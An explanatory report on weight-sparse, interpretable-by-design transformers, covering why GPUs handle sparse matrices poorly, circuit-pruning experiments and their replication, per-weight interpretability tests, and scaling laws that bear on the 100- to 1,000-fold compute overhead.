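# Whether Interpretable-by-Design Neural Networks Can Become Competitive as AI Hardware Changes

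## Weight-sparse networks and how chips multiply matrices

An interpretable-by-design neural network is trained from the start in a form people can read, instead of being trained in the ordinary way and deciphered afterwards. The clearest recent case is the weight-sparse transformer, a language model in which nearly all connections between units are zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained such models at OpenAI. In the sparsest, only about one connection in a thousand is nonzero. A circuit is the small set of units and connections that carries out one behaviour. For one simple task, closing a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark, they could draw the model's entire circuit in a single diagram. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction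 of the nonzero connections also make sense individually, far more than in an ordinary model.

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of equal ability. Some of the extra compute is due to today's chips, which are designed to multiply matrices full of nonzero numbers. Some of it may be inherent to the networks and would remain on any chip. Whether new hardware could make interpretable networks competitive depends on how large each share is.

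Whether interpretable networks can become competitive matters because the strongest AI systems are dense networks, in which nearly all weights are nonzero, and these are hard to interpret. Each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to do several unrelated jobs. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) gives better oversight and early warning of unsafe or strategically misaligned behaviour as reasons for wanting to interpret networks. If interpretable networks remain far more expensive than dense ones, developers competing on ability will keep building dense ones. The strongest models will then not be interpretable by design, and anyone who wants to understand them will have to analyse them after training.

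### What "competitive" can mean

The strictest standard is parity, meaning equal ability at equal cost. Gao and colleagues do not expect weight-sparse networks to meet it, calling them "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

A looser standard is that readable networks stay a fixed number of years behind the best models. Suppose a readable network costs *k* times as much as a dense one of the same ability, and the cost of reaching any given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year. A developer who spends the same budget on readable networks then trails by log *k* / log *g* years. If costs fell tenfold a year, readable networks that cost 100 times as much would lag by two years, and those that cost 1,000 times as much would lag by three. The formula assumes that every improvement that makes dense networks cheaper also makes readable ones cheaper by the same factor. If chips get better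 only at multiplying dense matrices, *k* rises and the lag grows. Gao and colleagues have a modest version of this goal, which is to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They would study these models for recurring circuit patterns that might also appear in much larger dense ones.

The third standard is usefulness in narrow settings where inspection is worth the extra compute. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model only on text that involves a topic such as deception or refusal, and coupling it to a dense model to help explain what the dense model does with such text. The dense model would still produce the outputs. The extra compute that rules out a sparse general-purpose system may be acceptable for a task this narrow.

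### Weights, activations and the transformer

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, called activations, and computes a new list. In the basic layer that Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, describe, each output unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear activation function:

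*y* = φ(*Wx* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of inputs, *W* the matrix of weights, *b* the biases and φ the activation function. Without φ, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. Each row of *W* corresponds to one output unit and each column to one input, so a zero in row 3, column 7 means that unit 3 has no connection to input 7. To understand what a unit computes, a person has to account for every nonzero weight in its row. There can be thousands of these in a dense model, compared with a few dozen in OpenAI's sparse models.

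Training sets the weights. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one gives zero. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, adjusts all the weights to lower it, and repeats this over many batches of text. Gao and colleagues measure capability by loss, so a sparse and a dense model "of equal ability" have equal loss.

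The transformer, the design behind current language models, stacks many copies of two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. Three weight matrices turn each token's activations into a query, a key and a value. The block compares each token's query with the keys of that token and those before it, converts the scores into shares that sum to one, and averages the values weighted by those shares. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then processes each token separately, using a weight matrix, an activation function and a second weight matrix. Most of a transformer's work is therefore matrix multiplication, so a chip's speed at that operation largely determines what the model costs.

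### Kinds of sparsity

Matrices with the same number of zeros can behave very differently on a chip, depending on where the zeros are. In the grids below, *w* stands for any nonzero weight. The first three matrices each keep 8 of 16 weights. The fourth keeps all 16, and the column to its right is the input.

```
Unstructured    2:4           Block (2x2)    Activation

w w 0 w         w 0 w 0       w w 0 0        w w w w    x1
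0 0 0 0         0 w w 0       w w 0 0        w w w w    0
w w w 0         w 0 0 w       0 0 w w        w w w w    x3
0 0 w w         0 0 w w       0 0 w w        w w w w    0
```

In unstructured sparsity, the zeros can be anywhere in the matrix. Gao and colleagues' models are of this kind because, after each training step, the researchers keep only the largest weights in each matrix, wherever they are, and set the rest to zero. To skip the zeros, a program must store the position of each remaining weight. In a matrix 2,048 columns wide, the usual width in their experiments, a column number takes 11 bits, compared with 16 bits for a typical weight.

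The 2:4 pattern requires at least two zeros in every group of four neighbouring values. Recent Nvidia matrix units can skip these zeros, and two bits are enough to record each remaining weight's position in its group. The first and third rows of the unstructured example don't fit the pattern because each has three nonzero weights. The pattern also removes only half the weights, while Gao and colleagues remove 99.9%.

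Block sparsity sets whole rectangular blocks of weights to zero. The chip can treat each remaining block as a small dense matrix and skip the rest. The unstructured example has just as many zeros, but all four of its 2-by-2 blocks contain a nonzero weight, so a block-based program couldn't skip any of them. But blocks make a network harder to read, because every unit in a block connects to every input of that block, and the blocks that suit a chip are much larger than 2 by 2.

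With activation sparsity, the zeros are in the input. They often come from the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the fourth grid, the second and fourth inputs are zero, so the second and fourth columns of weights contribute nothing and half the multiplications are unnecessary. The next input may have zeros in different places, so the program has to find them again each time. Gao and colleagues combine sparse weights with mild activation sparsity, leaving about one activation in four nonzero.

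A mixture of experts, a common design in large language models, is often called sparse too. It contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. If a model uses 2 of its 16 experts for a token, it skips the arithmetic for seven eighths of the expert weights. Each unit in a chosen expert is still connected to every input, though, so it has no fewer connections to explain. Gao and colleagues therefore class the design as weight-dense. Tasou and colleagues leave it out of most of their survey of sparse computation because it runs on ordinary dense multiplications.

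### One multiplication on a GPU

Developers train and run many large models on GPUs (graphics processing units). According to Nvidia's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, a GPU consists of many processors that reach a large main memory through a shared cache; the company's A100 has 108 processors and 80 gigabytes of main memory. Each processor also has a small, fast memory on the chip. Matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores, multiply small dense blocks of numbers. Arithmetic that does not fit into such blocks goes to general-purpose circuits called CUDA cores. Gao and colleagues cite about 989 trillion operations per second for the matrix units of the H100, a later Nvidia chip, and about 60 trillion for everything else.

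A kernel is a low-level program that carries out one operation on a chip. A kernel for matrix multiplication, as NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* (2023) explains, divides the output matrix into rectangular tiles and shares them out among the processors. Each processor builds up its tile in stages:

1. A copy engine moves one contiguous tile of weights and one of activations from main memory into on-chip memory.
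2. The matrix unit multiplies the two tiles and adds the result to a running total. Steps 1 and 2 repeat until the processor has covered the full length of the rows and columns involved.
3. The processor applies any final operation, such as the activation function, and writes the finished output tile back to main memory.

In a well-written kernel these steps overlap, so that one tile loads while the matrix unit works on the one before.

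Tiles save time because on-chip memory lets the processor reuse each number it loads. MLC's *What Makes a Kernel Fast*, a chapter of a GPU programming guide, gives an example with 16-bit numbers. When the processor multiplies a 64-by-64 tile of weights by a 64-by-64 tile of activations, it loads 16,384 bytes and performs 524,288 operations, or 32 operations per byte. With an output tile of only 16 by 16, it performs 8 operations per byte, because each number loaded from main memory is used in 16 multiplications instead of 64.

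If only one weight in a thousand is nonzero and the nonzeros are placed at random, a 64-by-64 tile of 4,096 weights holds about four nonzeros. About 98% of such tiles contain at least one, so the kernel can skip almost none of them. If it treats the tiles as dense, the copy engine moves weights that are 99.9% zeros, and the matrix unit performs all 524,288 operations when only about 520 affect the result. NVIDIA's guide documents a milder case of the same waste. When a matrix is slightly too wide for its tiles, the kernel adds an extra tile at the edge, and that tile requires the full amount of arithmetic even if only 6% of it holds real data.

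The alternative is to store only the nonzero weights and their positions. A weight in column 7 then needs row 7 of the activations, and a weight in column 51 needs row 51, so the processor must collect rows from scattered addresses instead of copying them in bulk. Each collected row is usually used for one weight of the tile instead of 64, which removes most of the benefit of on-chip memory. Four isolated weights also don't fill a block for the matrix unit, so the work goes to the much slower CUDA cores. The write-back is affected least. If the list is unsorted, the products belong to output rows scattered across the matrix. Sorting the list by row fixes this, but the rows differ in length, so processors with short rows finish early and wait.

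### Memory-bound and compute-bound work

How much these losses matter depends on what limits the chip. A kernel moves data and does arithmetic, ideally at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long it takes. Work is memory-bound when moving data takes longer and compute-bound when arithmetic does. Which one applies depends on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, lists the H100's memory speed as 3.35 trillion bytes per second. Dividing the chip's 989 trillion operations per second by that figure gives a crossover of about 295 operations per byte, below which work is memory-bound. For the newer B200, MLC's round numbers give a crossover of about 250.

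In a dense layer, a matrix with *D* rows and *F* columns of 16-bit weights takes up 2*DF* bytes, and multiplying it by the activations of *B* tokens takes 2*BDF* operations. While *B* is small, the weights make up nearly all the data moved, so the intensity is about *B* operations per byte. The layer must therefore process around 300 tokens per load of its weights before an H100's matrix units become the limit.

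A model that writes text for one user produces one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before, and the chip must load all the model's weights again for every token. For a single matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, an H100 needs about 40 microseconds to load the weights and about 0.14 microseconds to do the arithmetic, so its matrix units are idle more than 99% of the time.

Training is different because the whole text already exists, so the model can process every position at once. In one example from *How To Scale Your Model*, 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens spread over 128 chips give each chip some 16,000 tokens per step. For the same 8,192-by-8,192 matrix, that is about 3,300 operations per byte, well above the threshold for being compute-bound. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) points out that reading a user's prompt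 resembles training in this respect.

A company that serves many users at once can raise the intensity of generation by batching their requests, so that the chip loads the weights once for all of them. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), batching does not help the attention computation, because the chip must still load separate stored keys and values for each conversation.

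Scattered weights are therefore a bigger handicap in training than in generating for one user. A sparse model might store each nonzero weight in two bytes and its position in two more. When generating for one user, it performs two operations for every four bytes loaded, or half an operation per byte. The CUDA cores of an H100 can perform about 18 operations per byte, so in principle losing the matrix unit should not slow generation, and leaving out the zeros reduces memory traffic. In training, where arithmetic is the limit, a kernel that falls back on the CUDA cores loses about 94% of the chip's peak rate.

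## Training experiments: what sparse weights gain and what they cost

Gao and colleagues accepted this handicap because they wanted to find out whether sparse weights make a language model readable, and they left fast sparse kernels for later. Their sparse models perform simple tasks with much smaller circuits than dense models of equal loss. A 2026 replication mostly reproduced the smaller circuits, but it also found that the method for extracting a circuit can give an inaccurate picture of what the model does.

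### Training with most weights at zero

The models are small transformers similar in design to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Most have 8 layers, a width of 2,048 and a context of 256 tokens. They were trained on 35 billion tokens of Python code generated by two versions of GPT-4. Of these, 10 billion are deliberately simple and repetitive, in the hope that interesting circuits would appear even in small models.

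At each training step, AdamW, a standard training algorithm, first adjusts every weight, including those that are currently zero. The program then keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix may keep two weights, currently 0.5 and 0.02. If the next adjustment moves one of the zeros to 0.03 and barely changes the other weights, the new weight stays and the 0.02 becomes zero. The model can therefore exchange one connection for another as it learns.

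Training starts with a dense model and steadily reduces the number of nonzero weights over the first half of the run, leaving about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. For the largest and sparsest models, spreading the reduction over 80% of training worked better. Sparser models also need larger steps, so Gao and colleagues make the step size inversely proportional to the square root of the number of nonzero weights. Cutting the number of nonzero weights a hundredfold raises the step size tenfold.

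The program also leaves every neuron at least four nonzero weights, because a neuron that loses its connections is wasted. The researchers are not sure they would do this again, since it raises the loss and may preserve irrelevant neurons, which would make a random sample of neurons look harder to interpret.

One part of the model is deliberately dense. This table has an entry for every pair of tokens, about 4.2 million for a vocabulary of 2,048, and adjusts the prediction of the next token using only the current one. Each entry is easy to read because it concerns a single pair, and the sparse weights no longer have to store which tokens commonly follow each other.

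### Finding a circuit by pruning

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks to measure how readable a model is. In each, the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one task, the correct continuation of a loop header is `in` for a `for` loop and a colon for a `while` loop. In another, a variable should be followed by `.add` if it was earlier assigned a set, or `+=` if it was assigned a string.

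They then look for the smallest circuit in the model that can do each task. The blocks of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, a list of activations for each token that every block reads from and adds its output to. A node in a circuit is one neuron, one channel of a query, key or value, or one place where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes.

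The search, called pruning, works as follows:

1. The program attaches an on/off switch to every node. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training data, so that it no longer responds to the prompt. This is mean ablation.
2. The program trains the switches while the model's weights stay fixed. It minimises the loss on the task plus a penalty for every node that is on. A switch that jumps between on and off gives the training algorithm no slope to follow, so the program substitutes the slope of a smooth curve.
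3. The program searches for the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches a chosen loss, normally 0.15. This corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

The result depends heavily on the search settings, so the researchers run the search 256 times for each combination of model and task. Their main score for a model is the geometric mean of its 20 circuits' edge counts.

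### Three circuits

The clearest circuit, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges, selects the quotation mark that closes a Python string. The closing mark must match the opening one, so the model has to retain information about which mark opened the string.

At the opening quotation mark, the first MLP block produces a detector signal, which is positive for either kind of mark, and a classifier signal, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the string is about to end, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The query at the last token is a constant positive number, so the head attends to the opening mark, where the detector is positive, and copies the classifier's value from there. That value raises the probability of a closing mark of the same kind.

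The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues therefore think a person could trace the circuit by following connections, without knowing the task in advance. Only some of its nodes keep the same meaning throughout the training data.

A second circuit determines whether a list should close with one square bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The average falls as the text gets longer, even if the number of open brackets stays the same. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but the same two among 50 tokens give 0.04, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. As this mechanism predicts, the model closes long nested lists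 with only one bracket. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list also causes the model to close the list with two.

These errors are good evidence that the explanation is right, because the researchers predicted them from the circuit and then found the long-list error in the unpruned model. Dense models of similar ability also make this error.

But the bracket circuit is much harder to trace than the string circuit. Its 6 main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string, has 100 edges. In that circuit, one attention head copies the variable's name onto the token that defines its type. When the name appears again, a second head uses it to find that token and copies the type.

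Gao and colleagues chose these three tasks because their circuits looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day, including time spent removing by hand the unnecessary nodes that pruning had left. In circuits for more complex tasks, a concept is often spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though less so than in dense models.

### Circuit size, ability and compute

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with the same training loss and found that the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at every level of task performance they tried. Freezing the nodes of a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact ruined performance on the task, so the circuit contains parts necessary for the task.

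The comparison may overstate how tangled dense models are. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that an ordinary model's computations can be described as sparsely with its own neurons as with sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks trained to break a model's activations into more readable parts.

Removing weights from a finished model does not seem to bring the same benefit. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), pruning a trained image model made its weights more modular but slightly increased its circuits' share of all nodes, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. The experiment used images and removed at most 90% of the weights, so it does not directly test the language models. It suggests, though, that a model has to learn with few connections for its circuits to shrink.

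Developers of a sparse model can change its size, its density or its training data, with different effects on loss and circuit size:

| Change | Loss | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same width | Higher | Smaller |
| Greater width, same number of nonzero weights | Lower | Smaller |
| More training tokens | Lower | Generally larger |

Greater width is the only one of these changes that improves both. Doubling the width quadruples the number of positions in each matrix. If the number of nonzero weights stays the same, each neuron has half as many connections on average, and there are more possible positions for them. But a chip that also processes the zeros has to do four times as much arithmetic.

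Gao and colleagues found that sparse models became less readable when trained on more data. They report this only for the range they tested, and do not explain it. Developers routinely use more data to improve models, so if the effect persists at larger scales, sparse models would lose some readability as they became more capable.

The researchers also could not scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Even on optimistic assumptions, they expect complex behaviour in a more capable model to need very large circuits, which people might be able to read only with automated tools. They acknowledge that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

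Their estimate of a 100-fold to 1,000-fold increase in compute covers both training and use. It applies to the current method, which they consider far from optimal. For example, many neurons stop activating during training, and the program may be slow to find good positions for the nonzero weights. The estimate also comes from small models, and the ratio could be different for large ones.

### Whether a pruned circuit matches the model

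A circuit is faithful if it performs a task in the same way as the full model. A small circuit that performs well can still be unfaithful. Pruning searches through an enormous number of subsets for one that gives the right answers, and freezing everything else changes the inputs to the remaining nodes. The search can therefore produce a solution that the full model never uses.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully satisfy causal scrubbing, a strict test of faithfulness with two requirements. First, swapping two activations of a node should make no difference if they are equivalent under the explanation. Second, if a node is irrelevant under the explanation, replacing its activation with any value it takes on the training data should do no harm. The circuits meet the first requirement only for some tasks. Mean ablation tests a weaker form of the second, because it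 substitutes only the node's average value. In early tests, the full requirement was much harder to satisfy.

In February 2026 a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program replicated the experiments on three tasks, using models trained on short English stories. The first task is to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. The second is to continue a sentence such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", matching the first person named. The third is to choose whether a sentence ends in a full stop or a question mark. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks, but on the punctuation task only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. Many of the circuits also looked interpretable.

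The replication then tested whether pruning could find a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the correct answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real "he" or "she" task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so circuit size is somewhat informative. But finding a small, accurate circuit is not enough to show that the model had already learned the behaviour.

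Pruned circuits for the real tasks could also misrepresent how the model works. In the full model, one attention head attends from the last token to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token, and the circuit works only because the remaining value channels respond almost exclusively to names. Other nodes change meaning, such as one that is positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned one.

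The clearest failure was on the sentences with two names. The prompts used for pruning always paired a man's name with a woman's, so a model could get the right answer either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. When both names have the same gender, only the first rule works. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it must mostly have been using the first rule. Of 100 pruning runs from different random starting points, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting pruned models used only the second rule and gave the right answer almost no probability when the genders matched.

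Part of the problem may be normalisation, which rescales a transformer's activations to a standard size. With most nodes off, the total activation is smaller, so normalisation magnifies what remains. A few nodes that contribute little in the full model can then determine the answer. When the researcher fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits needed to reach the same loss were much larger. These circuits also generalised better in the larger of the two models tested, but worse in the smaller one.

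Unlike the original, the replication froze nodes at zero instead of at their average, because this gave smaller circuits. Its author later thought that freezing them at the average might have been more faithful, although circuits for the simple "he" or "she" task would then have had about 100 nodes. Some of the failures may therefore be less severe with the original procedure.

The author concluded that the pruning algorithm is flawed, and that the results are weak evidence about whether sparse training itself is promising. This is a fair reading, but it leaves the 16-fold advantage in doubt, because Gao and colleagues measured circuit size with the same kind of pruning. Settling the matter would require repeating the comparison with a method that penalises unfaithful circuits. One option is to switch off random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, or subsets chosen to expose failures,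 instead of always switching off all of them, so that a circuit that relies on a lucky cancellation would fail.

### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim use no pruning. They ask whether a short description can predict where a single weight matters across all the text the model handles.

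For each weight, they set it to zero and find the places in a body of text where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads these passages and writes up to 100 candidate descriptions in the form of short Python functions, such as "the current token is a digit". They then test each description by switching the weight off everywhere except where the description applies:

recovery = 1 − (*L*<sub>described</sub> − *L*<sub>normal</sub>) / (*L*<sub>off</sub> − *L*<sub>normal</sub>)

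Here *L*<sub>normal</sub> is the loss of the unchanged model, *L*<sub>off</sub> the loss with the weight off everywhere, and *L*<sub>described</sub> the loss with the weight on only where the description applies. A good description has a recovery near 1. They also switch the weight on only where the description does *not* apply, which should recover almost nothing. A weight passes if the first recovery is at least 0.75 and the second at most 0.25. The description must also apply to no more than half of all tokens, since otherwise the description "everywhere" would pass the first test.

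One weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters at the Python keywords `import` and `from`. Switching it off everywhere raises the average loss by 0.00042. Switching it back on only at these two words removes the whole increase, while switching it back on everywhere else removes none of it.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested this model, a sparse and a dense model from the replication, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on varied text. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed on the text used to write the descriptions, on one new sample, and reliably across ten new samples:

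| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Replication, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Replication, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The ratio between sparse and dense models grows as the test gets stricter. An earlier version of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the column for one new sample. The ten-sample figures are more reliable because many dense weights passed the one-sample test by luck.

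A single weight in a dense model usually has little effect, so any description of it is hard to verify. This explains some of the difference in interpretability, but sparse models also did better when the researchers compared only weights with effects of similar size. About a quarter of the sparse weights with a large effect were reliably interpretable. Picking out the largest weights of a dense model would not be an easy substitute for this kind of test, because helpful and harmful connections in a trained transformer occur across the whole range of sizes, according to a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online research series.

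Describing a neuron's individual weights can add detail that its overall behaviour hides. One neuron in the sparse code model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these weights matter for one-digit numbers, and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers.

Still, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model failed the strictest test. Some may have a clear role that the descriptions could not express. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best description that used only the current token scored −0.98, far below the threshold of 0.75, but a description that could look back up to eight tokens scored 0.83. Changing the language model that writes the descriptions also shifts the percentages by as much as 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stays the same. And the descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes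 to the computation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore provide good evidence that sparse training makes the weights themselves more readable, but they do not come close to fully explaining the model.

### Comparing circuits between models

Gao and colleagues hope that patterns in sparse models will also appear in dense ones. Testing this requires a way to tell whether two models share a circuit, and the result can depend on small choices in the analysis.

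In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse models to predict the next step of simple proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. They listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each model's circuit, then divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 0.666, about the same as for two lists that share eight of their ten heads.

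But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by head number, which tended to put the same heads on both lists. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. For groups of connections, the overlap was 0.163, barely above the 0.155 expected by chance.

Low overlap does not prove that the models work differently, because two networks can carry out the same steps with different heads. In a pair of circuits that Sheng and Fu examined closely, the dense and sparse models followed a similar path through different components. A claim that two models share a mechanism must therefore be based on what their components do. Each model may also have more than one circuit to compare. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) formally defines this problem as two different circuits both keeping a model's accuracy within a small tolerance of its original level.

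The extracted circuits still contained nodes that helped the model combine rules. Sheng and Fu identified nodes that appeared in the circuits for proofs combining several rules but not in the circuits for the individual rules. When they disabled these nodes in the sparse model, its accuracy on the combined proofs fell from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, depending on the task, while its accuracy on the individual rules stayed at 99.5% or above.

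### Attempts at larger models

Sheng and Fu's sparse models are larger than most of the original ones, with about 416 million weights, of which about 104 million are nonzero at 75% sparsity and 42 million at 90%. But they are 100 to 250 times as dense as the sparsest models from Gao and colleagues. A neuron that could take input from 2,048 channels still takes input from about 512 of them at 75% sparsity and about 205 at 90%. The models also learned only a narrow family of proofs. They show that researchers can train networks with this many nonzero weights, but the main difficulty is keeping such networks readable while they learn more.

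In their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Gao and colleagues still describe scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge. Other researchers have tried to avoid training sparse models from scratch. For example, *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that further training an existing model to make its attention sparse produced circuits with up to 100 times fewer edges. This method reduces the links between tokens but leaves the weight matrices dense.

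## Where the hundredfold to thousandfold cost comes from

The estimate that weight-sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones includes both useful arithmetic and multiplications by zero. Better hardware can skip the zeros, but it cannot change how many nonzero weights a sparse model needs to match a dense one. No one appears to have published that number for language models as sparse as those of Gao and colleagues. Experiments at lower sparsity suggest that it may be no larger than the number of weights in the dense model. Training requires additional compute because some of its arithmetic stays dense even when nearly all the weights are zero.

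### A simple cost model

Suppose a dense model has *N* weights, and a sparse model trained on the same amount of text reaches the same loss. The sparse model's density, *d*, is the share of its weights that are nonzero. Its useful-work ratio, *r*, is its number of nonzero weights divided by *N*. The sparse model therefore has *rN* nonzero weights, scattered over *rN*/*d* positions.

A chip that treats the sparse matrices as dense multiplies at every position. A chip that skips the zeros does only *rN* multiplications per token, but usually does them more slowly. The sparse efficiency, *e*, is the number of useful operations per second on sparse weights divided by the number on dense weights, on the same chip. Compared with the dense model, the sparse model then costs:

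- *r*/*d* times as much if the chip treats it as dense
- *r*/*e* times as much if the chip skips the zeros

Skipping the zeros saves time whenever *e* is greater than *d*. At a density of 0.001, skipping them at a thousandth of the chip's dense speed takes the same time as processing them all. An ideal chip, with *e* = 1, would remove the factor 1/*d* completely and leave *r*.

The following table illustrates this for a density of 0.001, using invented values of *r*. The middle column uses *e* = 0.06, which is the peak speed of an H100's CUDA cores divided by the speed of its matrix units. Real sparse kernels do not reach that peak.

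| | Run as if dense | Skipping zeros, *e* = 0.06 | Skipping zeros, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1 | 1,000 times | 17 times | 1 time |
| *r* = 5 | 5,000 times | 83 times | 5 times |

Two models can need the same total compute on today's chips but differ in how much of it hardware could remove. A model with a density of 0.001 and *r* = 1 needs 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model when run as if dense, and so does a model with a density of 0.005 and *r* = 5. On an ideal chip, the first would need only as much compute as a dense model, and the second would still need five times as much.

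Gao and colleagues do not report *r*. If their range of 100 to 1,000 describes models with a density of 0.001 that run as if dense, *r* is between 0.1 and 1. If it describes models with a density of 0.01, *r* is between 1 and 10. Their estimate is too rough to tell which case is closer. Gao and colleagues have released the weights of their sparse models, so anyone can count the nonzero weights. Measuring *r* would also require training dense models of several sizes on the same Python code, to find how large a dense model must be to match each sparse model's loss.

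The count of nonzero weights also depends on which parts of the model it includes. With GPT-2's usual proportions, a model with 8 layers and a width of 2,048 has about 400 million weights in its attention and MLP matrices. At a density of 0.001, about 400,000 of them are nonzero. The model's dense table of token pairs has ten times as many entries as there are nonzero weights in those matrices, but it takes little compute because the model looks up only one row per token.

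Keeping other parts of the network dense may also reduce the overhead. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, the 2026 replication joined a sparse core to a dense output layer, which recovered more capability than fully sparse training.

### What scaling laws imply for *r*

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. The best-known one for dense language models, the Chinchilla law, is:

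*L* = *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup> + *E*

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, and researchers fit the other constants to their results.

Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, extended this law to sparse weights. They trained 48 language models and 112 image models at sparsities of 0, 50, 75 and 87.5%, removing the smallest weights gradually during training. In their formula, *N* counts only the nonzero weights, and the constant *A* becomes a term that depends on density:

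*L* = (*a d*<sup>*b*</sup> + *c*)/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup> + *E*

Setting the first term equal for a sparse and a dense model gives the useful-work ratio:

*r* = ((*a d*<sup>*b*</sup> + *c*)/(*a* + *c*))<sup>1/α</sup>

For the language models, *a* is 16.8, *b* is 0.722, *c* is 45 and α is 0.245. At 75% sparsity, *r* is therefore 0.46, so a dense model needs about 2.2 times as many weights to match the sparse one. The image models gave almost the same result. The law also fairly accurately predicted the loss of a much larger language model, which had 2.3 billion weights before pruning.

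A value of *r* below 1 means that a nonzero weight in a sparse model contributes more than a weight in a dense one. One reason is that the positions of the nonzero weights also carry information. At a density of 0.001, specifying those positions takes about 11 bits per nonzero weight, while the positions in a dense model carry no information. If *r* stayed below 1 at this density, sparse models would need less compute than dense ones on an ideal chip.

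Later studies used different models and training methods but found similar values. In *Compression Scaling Laws* (2025), Frantar, Evci and colleagues trained decoder-only language models, the same general design as GPT-2. A model with 75% of its weights at zero performed like a dense model with 62% as many positions. Since 25% of its weights were nonzero, *r* was 0.40. At 50% sparsity, *r* was 0.57. The researchers attribute the roughly 10% improvement over the 2023 values to better-tuned training.

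*The Journey Matters* (Jin, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) proposed a simpler law for models that start dense and lose weights during training. It replaces *N* in the Chinchilla formula with the average number of nonzero weights over the training run. The paper's models started with 58 to 468 million weights and ended at sparsities of up to 80%, and the law predicted their final loss with an average error of 0.016. At 80% sparsity, the average number of weights was about 40% of the starting number and the final number was 20%, so *r* was 0.5. This saving applies only to the finished model, because training it took as much compute as training the dense model it matched, even without counting multiplications by zero.

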